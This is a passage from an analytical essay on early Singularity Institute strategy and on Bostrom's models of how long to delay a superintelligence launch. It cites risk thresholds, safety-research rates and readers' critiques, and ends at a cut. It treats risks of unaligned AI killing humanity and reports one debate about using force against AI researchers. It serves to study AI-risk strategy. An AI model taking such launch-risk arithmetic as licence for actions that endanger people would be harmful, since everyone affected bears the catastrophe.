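The plan also ranked research by what else the money could do. Work on the necessary or critical path to a seed AI came first. Next, Yudkowsky put "optimable" projects, which would advance a Singularity directly but perhaps by another route. These could use unrestricted donations, but never at the expense of more important work. At the bottom were "grant priority" projects, such as useful studies in cognitive science, which could use only money and people that the main effort could not have used. A foundation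 that would pay for brain research but not for AI was a good source of funding for these. The ranking is a sensible way to allocate scarce resources, but it depends on identifying the critical path correctly, and Yudkowsky acknowledged in passing that he might have got it wrong.

If nanotechnology came first, he wanted part of humanity to be living in space. A survival station had to sustain life indefinitely and support a population that could grow into a reasonably sized culture. It also had to be in place before military nanotechnology existed, and out of the line of fire. He suggested preparing designs in advance, perhaps beginning with a single paper on what a station would need. He put saving the species before saving individuals, himself included, because he believed any survivors would eventually build an AI. This is an impersonal view in the sense used earlier, and a person-affecting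 view would hardly rank a few people in orbit above six billion on Earth.

He rated another fallback even higher. Programmers could design a seed AI in advance that used enormous searches to make up for its lack of intelligence, then run it as soon as nanotechnology produced fast enough computers. Failing that, surgeons might use nanomachines to enlarge someone's mind in an emergency, perhaps with fewer safety precautions. If a nuclear war set civilisation back by ten to fifty years, records of AI research stored in a place such as Australia might help AI win the second time.

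By April 2001 Yudkowsky had added a note to the plan saying that much of it was obsolete. The AI industry might be unnecessary, and a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, since the Institute did not intend to work in the open. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which might make it possible to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. The industry remained a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

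The same deadline that ruled out a private team in January 2000 favoured one after July, because Yudkowsky had changed his estimate of how much labour a seed AI would take. The note mentions no test of the new estimate and does not compare the safety of the two programmes, although a worldwide industry would have spread the means of building a seed AI far more widely than a single team. Around this time the Institute guessed that its AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably in about 2008 or 2010.

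### Friendly AI before nanotechnology

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky no longer treated the kind of AI as secondary. He now counted Unfriendly AI among the existential risks and asked when Friendly AI should arrive relative to other technologies. He still wanted it early, but gave different reasons.

The argument for putting Friendly AI ahead of nanotechnology safety is that a Friendly AI could help with nanotechnology, for example by working on defences while refusing to design weapons, whereas learning to handle nanotechnology safely would leave the danger from AI in place. Yudkowsky had argued elsewhere that AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but he now called this "logically beside the point". Even if AI were the more dangerous of the two, success with AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger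 from AI. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) put the two in the same order, and added that a superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology itself and so shorten the dangerous period between the first self-copying weapons and an adequate defence.

In terms of the three numbers above, both men were pointing out that humanity must survive two dangers in a row if AI comes second. That is a good reason to prefer AI first when *a* and *b* are equal. Extra years might still make *b* much larger than *a*, but Yudkowsky had two arguments that they would not.

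One concerned computing power. He pictured the intelligence needed to create an AI as a line that starts far above human ability and sinks as computers improve. Somebody creates AI when the line falls to the level of the best research team. The intelligence needed to work out a theory of Friendliness is a second line, which stays level because that task depends on understanding, not processing power. At first, anyone clever enough to build an AI is more than clever enough to make it Friendly. Later the AI line sinks below the Friendliness line, and teams can build an AI without knowing how to make it safe. With a single computer a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, somebody might even create an AI by accident.

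So he expected delay to bring AI within reach of less capable people but not to make Friendliness any easier. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive shortly after AI first became computationally feasible. He also expected public misinformation about AI to peak at the worst possible time, which gave him another reason to avoid delay.

He also argued that Friendliness would take relatively little effort. He predicted that even a project that put speed first would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. A careless rival would therefore gain little by leaving Friendliness out, and differences in funding and talent would probably matter more. He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that people could evolve an AI by trial and error. Friendliness might then take up most of the programmers' work, and any team that skipped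 it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive that situation with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. This is hard to reconcile with his plan from the year before, which would have multiplied the number of projects and included a brute-force fallback that would have run on that kind of hardware.

Yudkowsky concluded that people should pick the technology they favour and accelerate it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) had called for people to relinquish the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough to do so, and that computers would keep improving until a rogue state or a lone hacker could build what everyone else had given up. He also warned at length against the wish to refuse every risk, which becomes important when delay turns into stasis. Unlike relinquishment, supporting a favoured technology does some good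 from the first donation and doesn't require winning political power first. He recommended supporting Friendly AI either independently or through the Singularity Institute. The ranking deserves some extra scrutiny because the Institute put its own project first, though this doesn't make the ranking wrong.

### How the premises turned out

Nanotechnology did not arrive when expected. By 2026 nobody had built a general-purpose molecular assembler, so no war had been fought with one. Some self-described nanotechnology experts had also expected the technology to arrive. In a 2005 statement in a newsletter from IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, they felt safe predicting general-purpose molecular manufacturing but could not say when, if ever, human-level AI would come.

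A forecast can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. Bostrom explained in the same 2002 paper that a risk exists if people have some grounds for thinking that harm may follow, even if they later learn that the harm was never possible. Some physicists once feared that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and they were right to treat that as a risk until they could rule it out. Yudkowsky's fear was reasonable by this standard, but his confidence is harder to defend. Brown had told him in 1998 why molecular machines would be so difficult to design, and in October 2000 Leitl (2000), another member of the list, thought that world-ending technologies were still several decades away. Yudkowsky gave these doubts very little weight when he put the chance of nanotechnology by 2010 at 50%. If he had put *n* at 0.95 instead of about 0.3, even a modest gain in safety would have justified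 waiting.

His estimate of when AI would arrive at the then-current pace was much more accurate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the best language models of 2019 as barely coherent, and those of early 2023 as fluent and more broadly informed than any living person. But he was wrong about the method. In the *Plan* he expected AI to need a huge amount of brilliant hand-written code and rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. Language models learn from vast amounts of text by fairly general methods, and much of their progress has come from more computing power. Large companies that could afford that power took the lead, rather than a small private team or a crowd of volunteers.

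More computing power did make AI easier, as Yudkowsky claimed, but his claim that it would do nothing for Friendliness has held up less well. Systems trained on human writing learn a good deal about what people mean and want, and larger ones usually learn more. Researchers can also run safety experiments on these systems, which nobody could do in 2001. But a system can model what people want without pursuing it, so this help falls well short of a solution. Yudkowsky also wrote that if money turned out to matter more than cleverness, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers knew and accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. Money has turned out to matter a great deal, and nobody has such a theory yet.

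Nobody has tested Yudkowsky's estimate of ten times fewer programmer-hours, because nobody has built the kind of AI he had in mind. Even if it were correct, it would not show that safety adds little delay. If an AI took 1,000 years of programmers' labour and Friendliness another 100, a team of 100 people who could divide the work evenly would finish the AI alone in ten years, or both in eleven. But if Friendliness also required an idea that no one would have for twenty years, hiring more programmers would not help, and a rival team of the same size that ignored Friendliness would finish ten years before anyone had the idea. Yudkowsky's figure covers only the labour of putting a theory into practice. He granted that finding the theory might take great depth of understanding, but he did not estimate how long that would take.

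The claim that a Friendly AI would take care of the other dangers is also untested. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against the common view that people either fail to align AI and lose everything, or succeed and use it to solve all their other problems. AI that could do the work of human researchers would probably speed up technological change greatly and create a wide range of challenges that people would need to prepare for separately. If so, aligning AI would still reduce the danger from nanotechnology, but by less than Yudkowsky assumed, and the AI might make that danger arrive sooner.

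### Yudkowsky's retraction

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he stopped believing in his early programme in late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done. He had once assumed that the Singularity, if it came, would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even after he accepted that Friendliness was a problem, he did not really feel that failure was possible. He compared himself to a teenager who knows about car accidents but doesn't wear a seat belt.

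In terms of the earlier formula, he had discovered that *a* was close to zero for his own designs. In that case, the danger of nanotechnology cannot justify a hurried launch, because an AI that kills everyone does not protect them from a war that might do the same. It would be better to wait for a design with a real chance of success, however small the chance of living to see it.

He proposed saying "I'm not ready" and stopping. He found this very hard in a field that respected people who wrote code, or who at least claimed they would start once they had funding. The field had no accepted way for people to say that they intended to build an AI, did not yet know how to do it safely, and were working on the missing part. He thought fear for his status had held him back more than his wish to reach the Singularity quickly.

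People often told Eliezer Yudkowsky that if he delayed to work on safety, projects that ignored it would win. He had once made the same argument himself. In 2008 he answered that he was "not being graded on a curve". A project could be better than all its rivals and still kill everyone, because safety depends on whether the design works, not on how it compares with others.

This is a strong reply to a team whose design would certainly fail, but a weaker one if the team has some real chance of success. Suppose a careful project would succeed 20% of the time and a rival 5%, and the rival will launch next year whatever anyone does. Both chances are terrible, but the world is still better off if the careful project goes first. Participants in a 2006 mailing-list debate had already argued about faster, less safe teams of this kind.

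Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in a comment on the essay. He expected that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also thought that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that there is no point in building AI sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome, though he granted that thinking about how to build an AI might teach people something about making one safe. Legg's first point has held up quite well, since much safety research now consists of experiments on working systems. But even if he was right that the careful team would probably lose, that is no reason for it to launch something unsafe.

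Yudkowsky still thought that AI should come first. In a December 2002 message quoted by a commenter, he said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence if somebody could provide at least $100 million a year. He stayed with AI because nobody was paying enough attention for that, and computers kept improving. The Institute's attitude to dates did change, and the arrival of AI itself became the deadline. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wrote that they did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur, and that they suspected AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight. *So you want to save the world*, a later guide for would-be helpers, asks for mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers to solve the technical problems before the Singularity happens.

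### Stakes large enough to justify anything

A satirical EA Forum post, whose $3 quadrillion case for rushing was covered in the previous section, starts from Yudkowsky's 1999 forecasts and argues that vast stakes justify any budget. The writer asks for $1 million a year, claiming at least a 1 in 10⁴⁸ chance of creating Friendly AI within twenty years. On his assumption of 10⁵² future lives, that chance is worth 10,000 lives, or $30 million at $3,000 a life, so the grant would be a bargain. He adds that there is some chance of infinitely many future lives, in which case the right budget is infinite.

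The joke points to a real problem with ranking projects this way. Nobody can show that an applicant's chance of success is 10⁻⁴⁸ rather than 10⁻⁶⁰, or that his work wouldn't do more harm than good, so every applicant can claim a chance large enough to justify the grant. And once the stakes are infinite, all projects with any chance of success have the same expected value, so the calculation can't rank them.

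People can use large stakes to justify violence as well as generous grants. In an October 2000 exchange, Eugene Leitl reasoned that if he wrongly used force against reckless AI researchers, some researchers would die, whereas if the researchers were wrong, planets full of people would die across millions of light years. He found those odds acceptable. Yudkowsky replied that if Leitl wrongly stopped AI, grey goo would wipe out the Earth. Each argued that the other's proposal risked catastrophe, so the size of the stakes could not settle the disagreement. They needed to know how likely each catastrophe was, and their timelines differed by decades.

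The satire is wrong about the early Institute in one respect. Yudkowsky thought extinction was more likely than not and that a determined effort could change the odds substantially, so he was not multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous prize. In the appendix to his *Plan*, he even guarded against this kind of arithmetic, writing that navigation is the wrong tool for a decision if the advice is sensitive to small changes in one's picture of the world. But his own ranking was sensitive to the date of nanotechnology. If that date is twenty years later, where Leitl would have put it, there is no longer a case for a seed AI by 2010.

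## How long waiting for safer AI is worth it

In his early plans, Yudkowsky compared building AI soon with building it later, and his answer depended on when he expected nanotechnology to arrive. The simplest model leaves out time, while a timing model compares every possible launch date. A timing model requires estimates of the chance that a launch today would end in catastrophe, how fast safety research lowers that chance, and the rate at which people die, or civilisation risks destruction, during the wait.

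### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts from his figures of 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with a safe one. If a launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. At a 97% risk, people would have a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life, or 42 years on average.

The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years, a figure that Bostrom told a reader he had picked somewhat arbitrarily to make the point. If a safe superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67%, and if they were ten times as good, it would be 93%.

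The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. Another reader doubted this and imagined that only billionaires would. If one person in a hundred received the treatment and the rest still had 40 years, the average would be 53.6 years, and the limit would fall to about 25%. Bostrom leaves most questions about who would benefit outside the scope of his paper.

Passing this test means only that launching now is better than never launching. It could still be much worse than waiting. At 90% risk, launching now gives 140 expected years, compared with 40 for never launching. But if ten years of research would halve the risk to 45%, launching then would give about 610, even after allowing for the people who die during the wait.

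### When to stop waiting

Call the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe p, and suppose that safety research lowers it at rate g. After t years,

p = p₀ × e^(−gt)

where p₀ is the risk today and e is about 2.718. If g is 10% a year, a risk of 20% falls to about 12% in five years and 7% in ten. Research removes a fixed proportion of whatever risk remains, so each further year removes fewer percentage points, and at some point another year is no longer worth its cost.

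That point depends on what one wants to save. Binder (2021), whose short model Bostrom summarises, considered the survival of humanity. Let h be the yearly existential risk from everything except the launch. The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

e^(−ht) × (1 − p)

A little more waiting raises the chance of a good launch at the rate g × p. It also exposes that chance, 1 − p, to the hazard h. The best date comes when the gain and the loss are equal:

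g × p = h × (1 − p), so p = h / (g + h)

Humanity should wait while the risk is above this threshold and launch when the risk reaches it. If safety research makes no progress, g is zero and the threshold is 100%. Launching is then worthwhile at any risk below 100%, because a constant hazard would eventually destroy humanity anyway. This conclusion depends on h staying constant. If humanity could reduce the other dangers it faces, it would have much less reason to take the risk.

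Bostrom instead maximises the expected years of life of people alive today. Let m₀ be their yearly death rate before a launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. Their expected remaining years are

(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p) / m₁

The first part is the time they live before the launch. The second is the chance that they live to see it, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the average lifetime afterwards.

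A little more waiting now has two benefits. It makes the long life more likely, at the rate g × p, and people are alive while they wait. The cost is that some of them die before the launch, at the rate m₀, and lose their 1 − p chance of a long life. Measuring everything in units of that long life, the two sides balance when

g × p + m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p), so p = (m₀ − m₁) / (g + m₀)

With no safety progress, this threshold is 97%, the same limit as in the choice between now and never.

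### One risk, two very different waits

Suppose that a launch today would carry a 20% risk, g is 10% a year and h is 0.1% a year. The formula for humanity's survival then gives a threshold of just under 1%, and research takes about 30 years to bring the risk that low. The formula for life-years gives a threshold of 19.4%, so the wait is only three and a half months.

Everyone in this example agrees about the danger of AI and the speed of research. The waits differ because each living person faces a 2.5% chance of death every year, 25 times the assumed hazard to the species, h. The 30 years is a guess too, since nobody knows h. If h were 1% a year, the wait would be about eight years. If it were 0.003% a year, the combined figure from earlier estimates for nuclear war, climate change and natural dangers, the wait would be about 65 years.

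Bostrom's own table gives 8.1 months for the life-years case instead of three and a half, because he treats 10% as the fall over a full year, which makes g about 10.5%. This small change more than doubles the wait because the starting risk is so close to the threshold, so the difference between four months and eight should not be treated as a finding.

If the model gives a wait of three years today, it will give two years next year, because research will have lowered the risk towards the threshold, which stays the same. One reader, who didn't account for the falling risk, worried that the model would give three years again next year and so postpone a launch for ever, because the people alive then will also have 40 years left on average.

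The speed of safety research has a less obvious effect. If the starting risk is 50%, the life-years formula gives these waits:

- With slow progress of 2% a year, the threshold is 54%, so the best choice is to launch at once.
- With medium progress of 10% a year, the best wait is 9.5 years.
- With fast progress of 50% a year, it is 4.8 years.

The longest worthwhile wait is about 9.6 years, when safety research progresses at roughly 8% a year. If progress is much slower, the deaths that occur during the wait outweigh the added safety. Waiting long also makes little sense when progress is much faster, because researchers remove most of the danger within a few years. So two people may both want to launch soon, one because safety research is going badly and the other because it is going well.

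Under the model, slow research can justify launching at 50% risk, which is alarming. The model treats g as fixed, but governments and companies could raise it by hiring more safety researchers. If they raised it from 2% to 10%, it would become worthwhile to wait 9.5 years, by which time the risk would be about 19%.

### Impatience, better lives and fear of loss

Bostrom then changes what people want from their extra years. His results for safety progress of 10% a year are:

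| What people value | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all counted equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| The same, with each future year discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounted years, with life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with each extra amount of life worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting, which means valuing a year of life less the further off it is, makes people prefer a later launch here. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years they could expect from a successful launch are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years they already expect are worth 18. The potential gain falls from 35 times what they stand to lose to less than twice as much, so they accept less risk. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of only 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching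 at once to waiting 29 years.

If life after a launch is both longer and much better, impatience can shorten the worthwhile wait, because each year of waiting postpones the better life. Starting from a 50% risk, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life becomes longer and twice as good. If life only gets longer, the same increase lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years.

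A better future cannot justify every risk, though. Once life after launch is good enough, the main aim is to reach it, and a failed launch prevents that just as death during the wait does. With a 3% discount rate and a starting risk of 50%, it would still be worth waiting about three and a half years even if life after launch were infinitely good.

People may also value extra life less the more they already expect. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails. He models this by making the value of x discounted, quality-adjusted years proportional to x^0.74, a curve based on studies of how people value length of life. A person with these preferences would refuse the coin flip for twice as much life but accept it for about 2.6 times as much.

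When the risk starts at 50%, this caution lengthens the wait by less than two years, and the launch still goes ahead at a risk of 21%. Bostrom tries flatter and steeper curves and gets similar waits, between 7.7 and 9.0 years. But nobody has ever had to choose between 40 years of life and a chance of 1,400. Someone who would refuse the coin flip however many years it offered is more cautious than any of these curves allow.

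### Those who cannot wait

The best launch date varies within the population because people's death rates differ. The same stopping rule works for one person if m₀ is that person's own death rate. With safety progress of 10% a year, a patient with a 20% chance of dying this year gains life expectancy from a launch at any risk below 66%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that a successful launch would give everybody, so on length of life alone, that person should not yet accept any risk.

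Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less time to wait for better odds, and people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. He does not calculate how much earlier the launch should be.

The old have fewer years left than the young but have already had more, so it is not obvious that they are worse off. Bostrom thinks that years already lived should not count against anyone. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a therapy that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it merely because he has lived less.

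On another view, a human life is complete after about seventy years, and later years add little. The old then have almost nothing to lose from a launch, while the young risk missing their first seventy years. Anyone who accepts this view and gives priority to the worst off would favour the young and want a significantly later launch. Bostrom suspects that the view appeals to people because old age today brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which a superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their next year, but only weak evidence of how much anyone would value another year after living for centuries.

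### Economic growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2024) studied a related choice. In Bostrom's summary, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The total risk grows the longer the AI runs, instead of coming all at once at launch, so the planner chooses when to stop the AI rather than when to start it.

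Jones found that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. As an example not taken from his paper, suppose that AI would double everyone's income ten times, and that the first doubling makes life 10% better. If every later doubling adds another 10% of the original value, life ends up twice as good, and a planner who compares only the start and the end should accept a total extinction risk of up to 50%. If each doubling instead adds half as much as the one before, the total gain is just under 20%, and the highest acceptable risk is about 17%.

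Jones also found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if the AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. His earlier work with Robert Hall suggests why. As people get richer, they gain less from spending more in any given year, but another year of life stays valuable. This supports Bostrom's emphasis on longevity, but it also means that the case for tolerating high risk depends heavily on the assumption that AI can extend lives.

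Growth can also affect the dangers themselves. Aschenbrenner (2020), whom Bostrom also summarises, argued that humanity is now advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection against them. Faster growth might improve the odds of long-run survival by shortening this period, even if it raised the risk in the near term. In the stopping rule for humanity's survival, h would then fall as the world gets richer. But growth from sources other than superintelligence would lower h too, making a longer wait for superintelligence safer.

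### With the real death rate

In these models, one in 40 people dies each year (about 550,000 a day), more than three times the real rate of 0.78%. The difference hardly affects the choice between now and never, which depends on how long people live on average, but it matters a great deal for timing, because the harm from waiting another year is measured by the number of people who die in that year.

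The life-years rule still works if death rates change over time, provided that m₀ is the death rate when the decision is made. If m₀ is 0.78% instead of 2.5%, the threshold in the earlier example falls from 19.4% to 6.5%, and the wait grows from three and a half months to about 11 years.

| Starting risk and yearly safety progress | Life-years, 2.5% death rate | Life-years, 0.78% death rate | Humanity's survival, 0.1% hazard |
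|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling at 10% | 3.5 months | 11 years | 30 years |
| 50%, falling at 2% | None | 34 years | 118 years |
| 50%, falling at 10% | 9.5 years | 20 years | 39 years |
| 50%, falling at 50% | 4.8 years | 7.2 years | 11 years |

The longest waits calculated at the 0.78% death rate are overestimates, because the model counts only people alive today, and their death rate will rise as they age. If it had risen to 1% by the time of the decision, the 11-year wait would shrink to between eight and nine years. Roughly a decade is therefore a fair estimate for that example, but the 34 years in the row below is clearly too high.

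The correction is smaller if people want a better life as well as a longer one. With a 3% discount rate, a starting risk of 20% and life twice as good after launch, the best wait is about two years at the real death rate, instead of none. If life would be ten times as good, launching at once is still best, but mostly because people are impatient for a better life rather than because so many are dying. Someone who argues for speed by citing daily deaths can't use that result without also defending a guess about how good life would become.

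Another reader rebuilt Bostrom's basic model and found a mistake in his table of waiting times. For a 95% risk and progress of 1% a year, the wait should be about 31.4 years, not 14.3. The rest of the table matched the rebuilt model, and the error does not affect his general pattern.

### Killing most people to extend the lives of a few

Several readers rejected how the models measure a good outcome. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his models can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch kills, as well as the chance that it kills everyone. One reader pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. It would therefore pass the now-or-never test, though almost everyone would find it monstrous.

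The reader added that a 97% chance of killing everybody is arguably even worse than killing 97% of people for certain, because the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild. Anyone who cares at all about later generations and rejects the certain killing should reject the gamble too.

Bostrom replied that he had never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it ignores fairness and the falling value of extra years, which he considers later in the paper. He also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting technological progress continue, even if the numbers match. A lottery that gave everyone the same chance would still leave some people dead and others with enormous lifespans, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes.

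The reader answered that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then under the basic timing model, the best time to launch is while the risk is still 32%. That risk would be equivalent to the certain loss of about 2.6 billion people.

Bostrom's distinction between killing and letting progress continue is weakest for the people who would launch the system. They would be doing something they believed had a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, most of whom would not have consented. His point about equality is stronger, since a shared gamble does treat everyone alike, but for someone who values later generations, it cannot outweigh the loss of all of them. The objection does not change the arithmetic, but it shows that a rise in average life expectancy is not enough to make a launch permissible, which Bostrom accepts.

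Other readers complained that the models include no outcome worse than death. One feared that powerful people might align a superintelligence with their own wishes and keep everybody else in servitude forever. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one would be good, the now-or-never limit would fall from 97% to about 49%. Another reader thought Bostrom had excluded such outcomes because they are too exotic for a paper about ordinary considerations, but people already suffer fates they consider worse than death. To include such outcomes, the timing models would need an estimate of their probability, and nobody has a reliable one.

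### People who care about their descendants

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the forum version of Bostrom's paper that ordinary people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. In his view, the analysis let a utilitarian planner schedule the heart patient's operation without considering the patient's own preferences.

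Bostrom answered that he regards the person-affecting view as one member of a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which different moral theories each get some weight, and not as the whole truth. He thinks it useful to work out what each theory implies. He also argued that family feeling may roughly cancel out, because love for one's children is a reason to wait while love for one's ageing parents is a reason to hurry.

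That reply works for relatives who are already alive, but not for future generations. Unborn people aren't ageing, so concern for them favours only waiting. Bostrom acknowledged that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

Another critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned as the paper does, they would have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He thought it wrong to base public decisions on a view that gives no weight to whether anyone comes after us. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on comforts for people alive today, and they leave their successors large debts.

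The critic agreed that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said this is very different from not caring whether future generations exist. A defender of the paper pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked about human extinction in the simplest terms did not find it uniquely bad. This evidence counts against treating extinction as infinitely worse than other disasters, but it does not support the models' assumption that people would give extinction no weight at all.

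Even limited concern for future generations makes the wait much longer. The reader who found the mistake in the table also reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Every wait in the table grew by at least four years. For people willing to give up half their life expectancy, every wait was at least 28 years.

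Giving up 10% of an expected 1,120 years means losing 112 years, more than almost anyone lives today. In exchange, the chance that the launch ends humanity falls from about 19% to 6%, so a person gives up roughly nine expected years of life for each percentage point. Some people would refuse that trade. Waiting five years instead of a few months lowers the risk from 19% to 12% and means losing about 30 expected years, or about four for each percentage point. These figures also use the exaggerated death rate. At the real rate, people alive today would lose no expected years of life on average by waiting about a decade, and concern for their descendants is a reason to wait even longer.

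## Developing quickly and pausing before launch

In the models so far, every year of safety research is equally productive and the world can launch a superintelligence at any time. But nobody can launch one yet, and researchers may learn much faster once they have a real system to study. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the years before a launchable system exists and any deliberate pause before launch. He suggests, with reservations, being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then being ready to pause before launching it.

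### Why a late month buys more safety

Before the system exists, safety researchers can study weaker systems and work out methods that might carry over, but they can't check them on the system that matters. Once it exists, they can probe it under controlled conditions, raise its abilities slowly while watching for failures, and use those abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", a burst of progress that fades as researchers use up the easiest improvements. He assumes the following schedule, from which the monthly figures follow:

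| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Monthly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: before the system exists | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% | 0.4% or 0.9% |
| 2a: very fast progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 9.5% |
| 2b: fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 2.4% |
| 2c: medium progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 0.4% or 0.9% |
| 2d: very slow progress | No end | 2% | 0.2% |

Suppose the risk is 50%. A month of research just after the system appears lowers it by nearly five percentage points, while a month of research beforehand, which reduces the risk at a rate of 5% a year, lowers it by about a fifth of a point. Roughly five million people die in either month, so the later month lowers the risk over twenty times as much for the same number of deaths.

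This advantage lasts only 16 months. In that time researchers cut the risk by 48%, which would take more than 12 years at 5% a year. After that, another month of pausing achieves no more than a month of research did before the system existed.

Bostrom has other reasons to prefer a late pause. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Hardware and algorithms may also keep improving during an early pause, so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends. He also thinks leaders may have more control over a final pause than over how long development takes, which depends largely on technical difficulty and competition.

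### Eight scenarios

Bostrom combines the four possible lengths of Phase 1 with the two rates of progress to get eight scenarios. He keeps the 3% discount rate, the doubled quality of life and the falling value of extra years from his earlier model. The starting risk is the risk of a launch today, before any further research. The last column shows the best launch date if people can also shorten Phase 1.

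| Years until the system exists | Yearly progress in Phases 1 and 2c | Best pause, 20% starting risk | Best pause, 50% starting risk | Best pause, 95% starting risk | Best launch from today, 50% starting risk, if Phase 1 can be shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 0 | 10% | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 5 | 5% | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 5.0 years | 1.3 years |
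| 5 | 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.5 years | 4.1 years |
| 10 | 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 10% | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 1.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 20 | 5% | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 10% | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 4.1 years |

Many of these pause lengths follow directly from the assumed lengths of the phases. Progress suddenly slows 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years after the system appears, and 32 of the 44 pauses in Bostrom's full table end at exactly one of those moments. He gives no data for the phase lengths, only rough guesses such as "weeks to months" for the fastest phase. The scenarios therefore support the claim that if progress starts fast and then slows sharply, the best time to launch is often when it slows, but they are not evidence that the right pause is four months rather than two years.

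When people can shorten Phase 1, the best launch date no longer depends on how long development would otherwise have taken. With a 50% starting risk and 5% progress, the best date is 1.3 years away whether the system would have arrived in five, ten or twenty years. In the model, people build the system at once, take the 16 months of rapid progress and then launch. The slow research they skip would have made the launch safer, but not by enough to make up for the deaths during the wait. At a starting risk of 95%, they should still take about ten years, because so much danger would remain after the rapid progress ended.

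Skipping that research makes the launch much more dangerous. In the scenario with a 20-year Phase 1 and 5% progress, the risk would be about 10% for a launch on the ordinary schedule and 26% for the accelerated launch. Hurrying is still the better choice in Bostrom's model because he assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, so about 41% of those alive today would die before the later launch. Under that assumption, hurrying raises the share of people alive today who live to see a successful launch from 53% to 72%.

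At the real death rate of 0.78%, the comparison reverses: about 73% of living people would live to see a successful launch if the world hurried, and 76% if it did not. Accounting for the ageing of today's population narrows the gap but does not restore the large advantage of hurrying. Neither date is the best one. With Bostrom's other assumptions unchanged, the real death rate moves the best launch date from 1.3 years away to between six and seven years away, so there would be no reason to speed up a system that would arrive in five years anyway.

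The joint calculation also assumes that researchers get the same windfall however little they have prepared. Researchers who had spent twenty years on theory and testing methods would probably know better what to look for in the first few months than researchers who got the system tomorrow. If so, shortening Phase 1 would reduce the rapid progress that is supposed to justify it.

### Letting test results set the date

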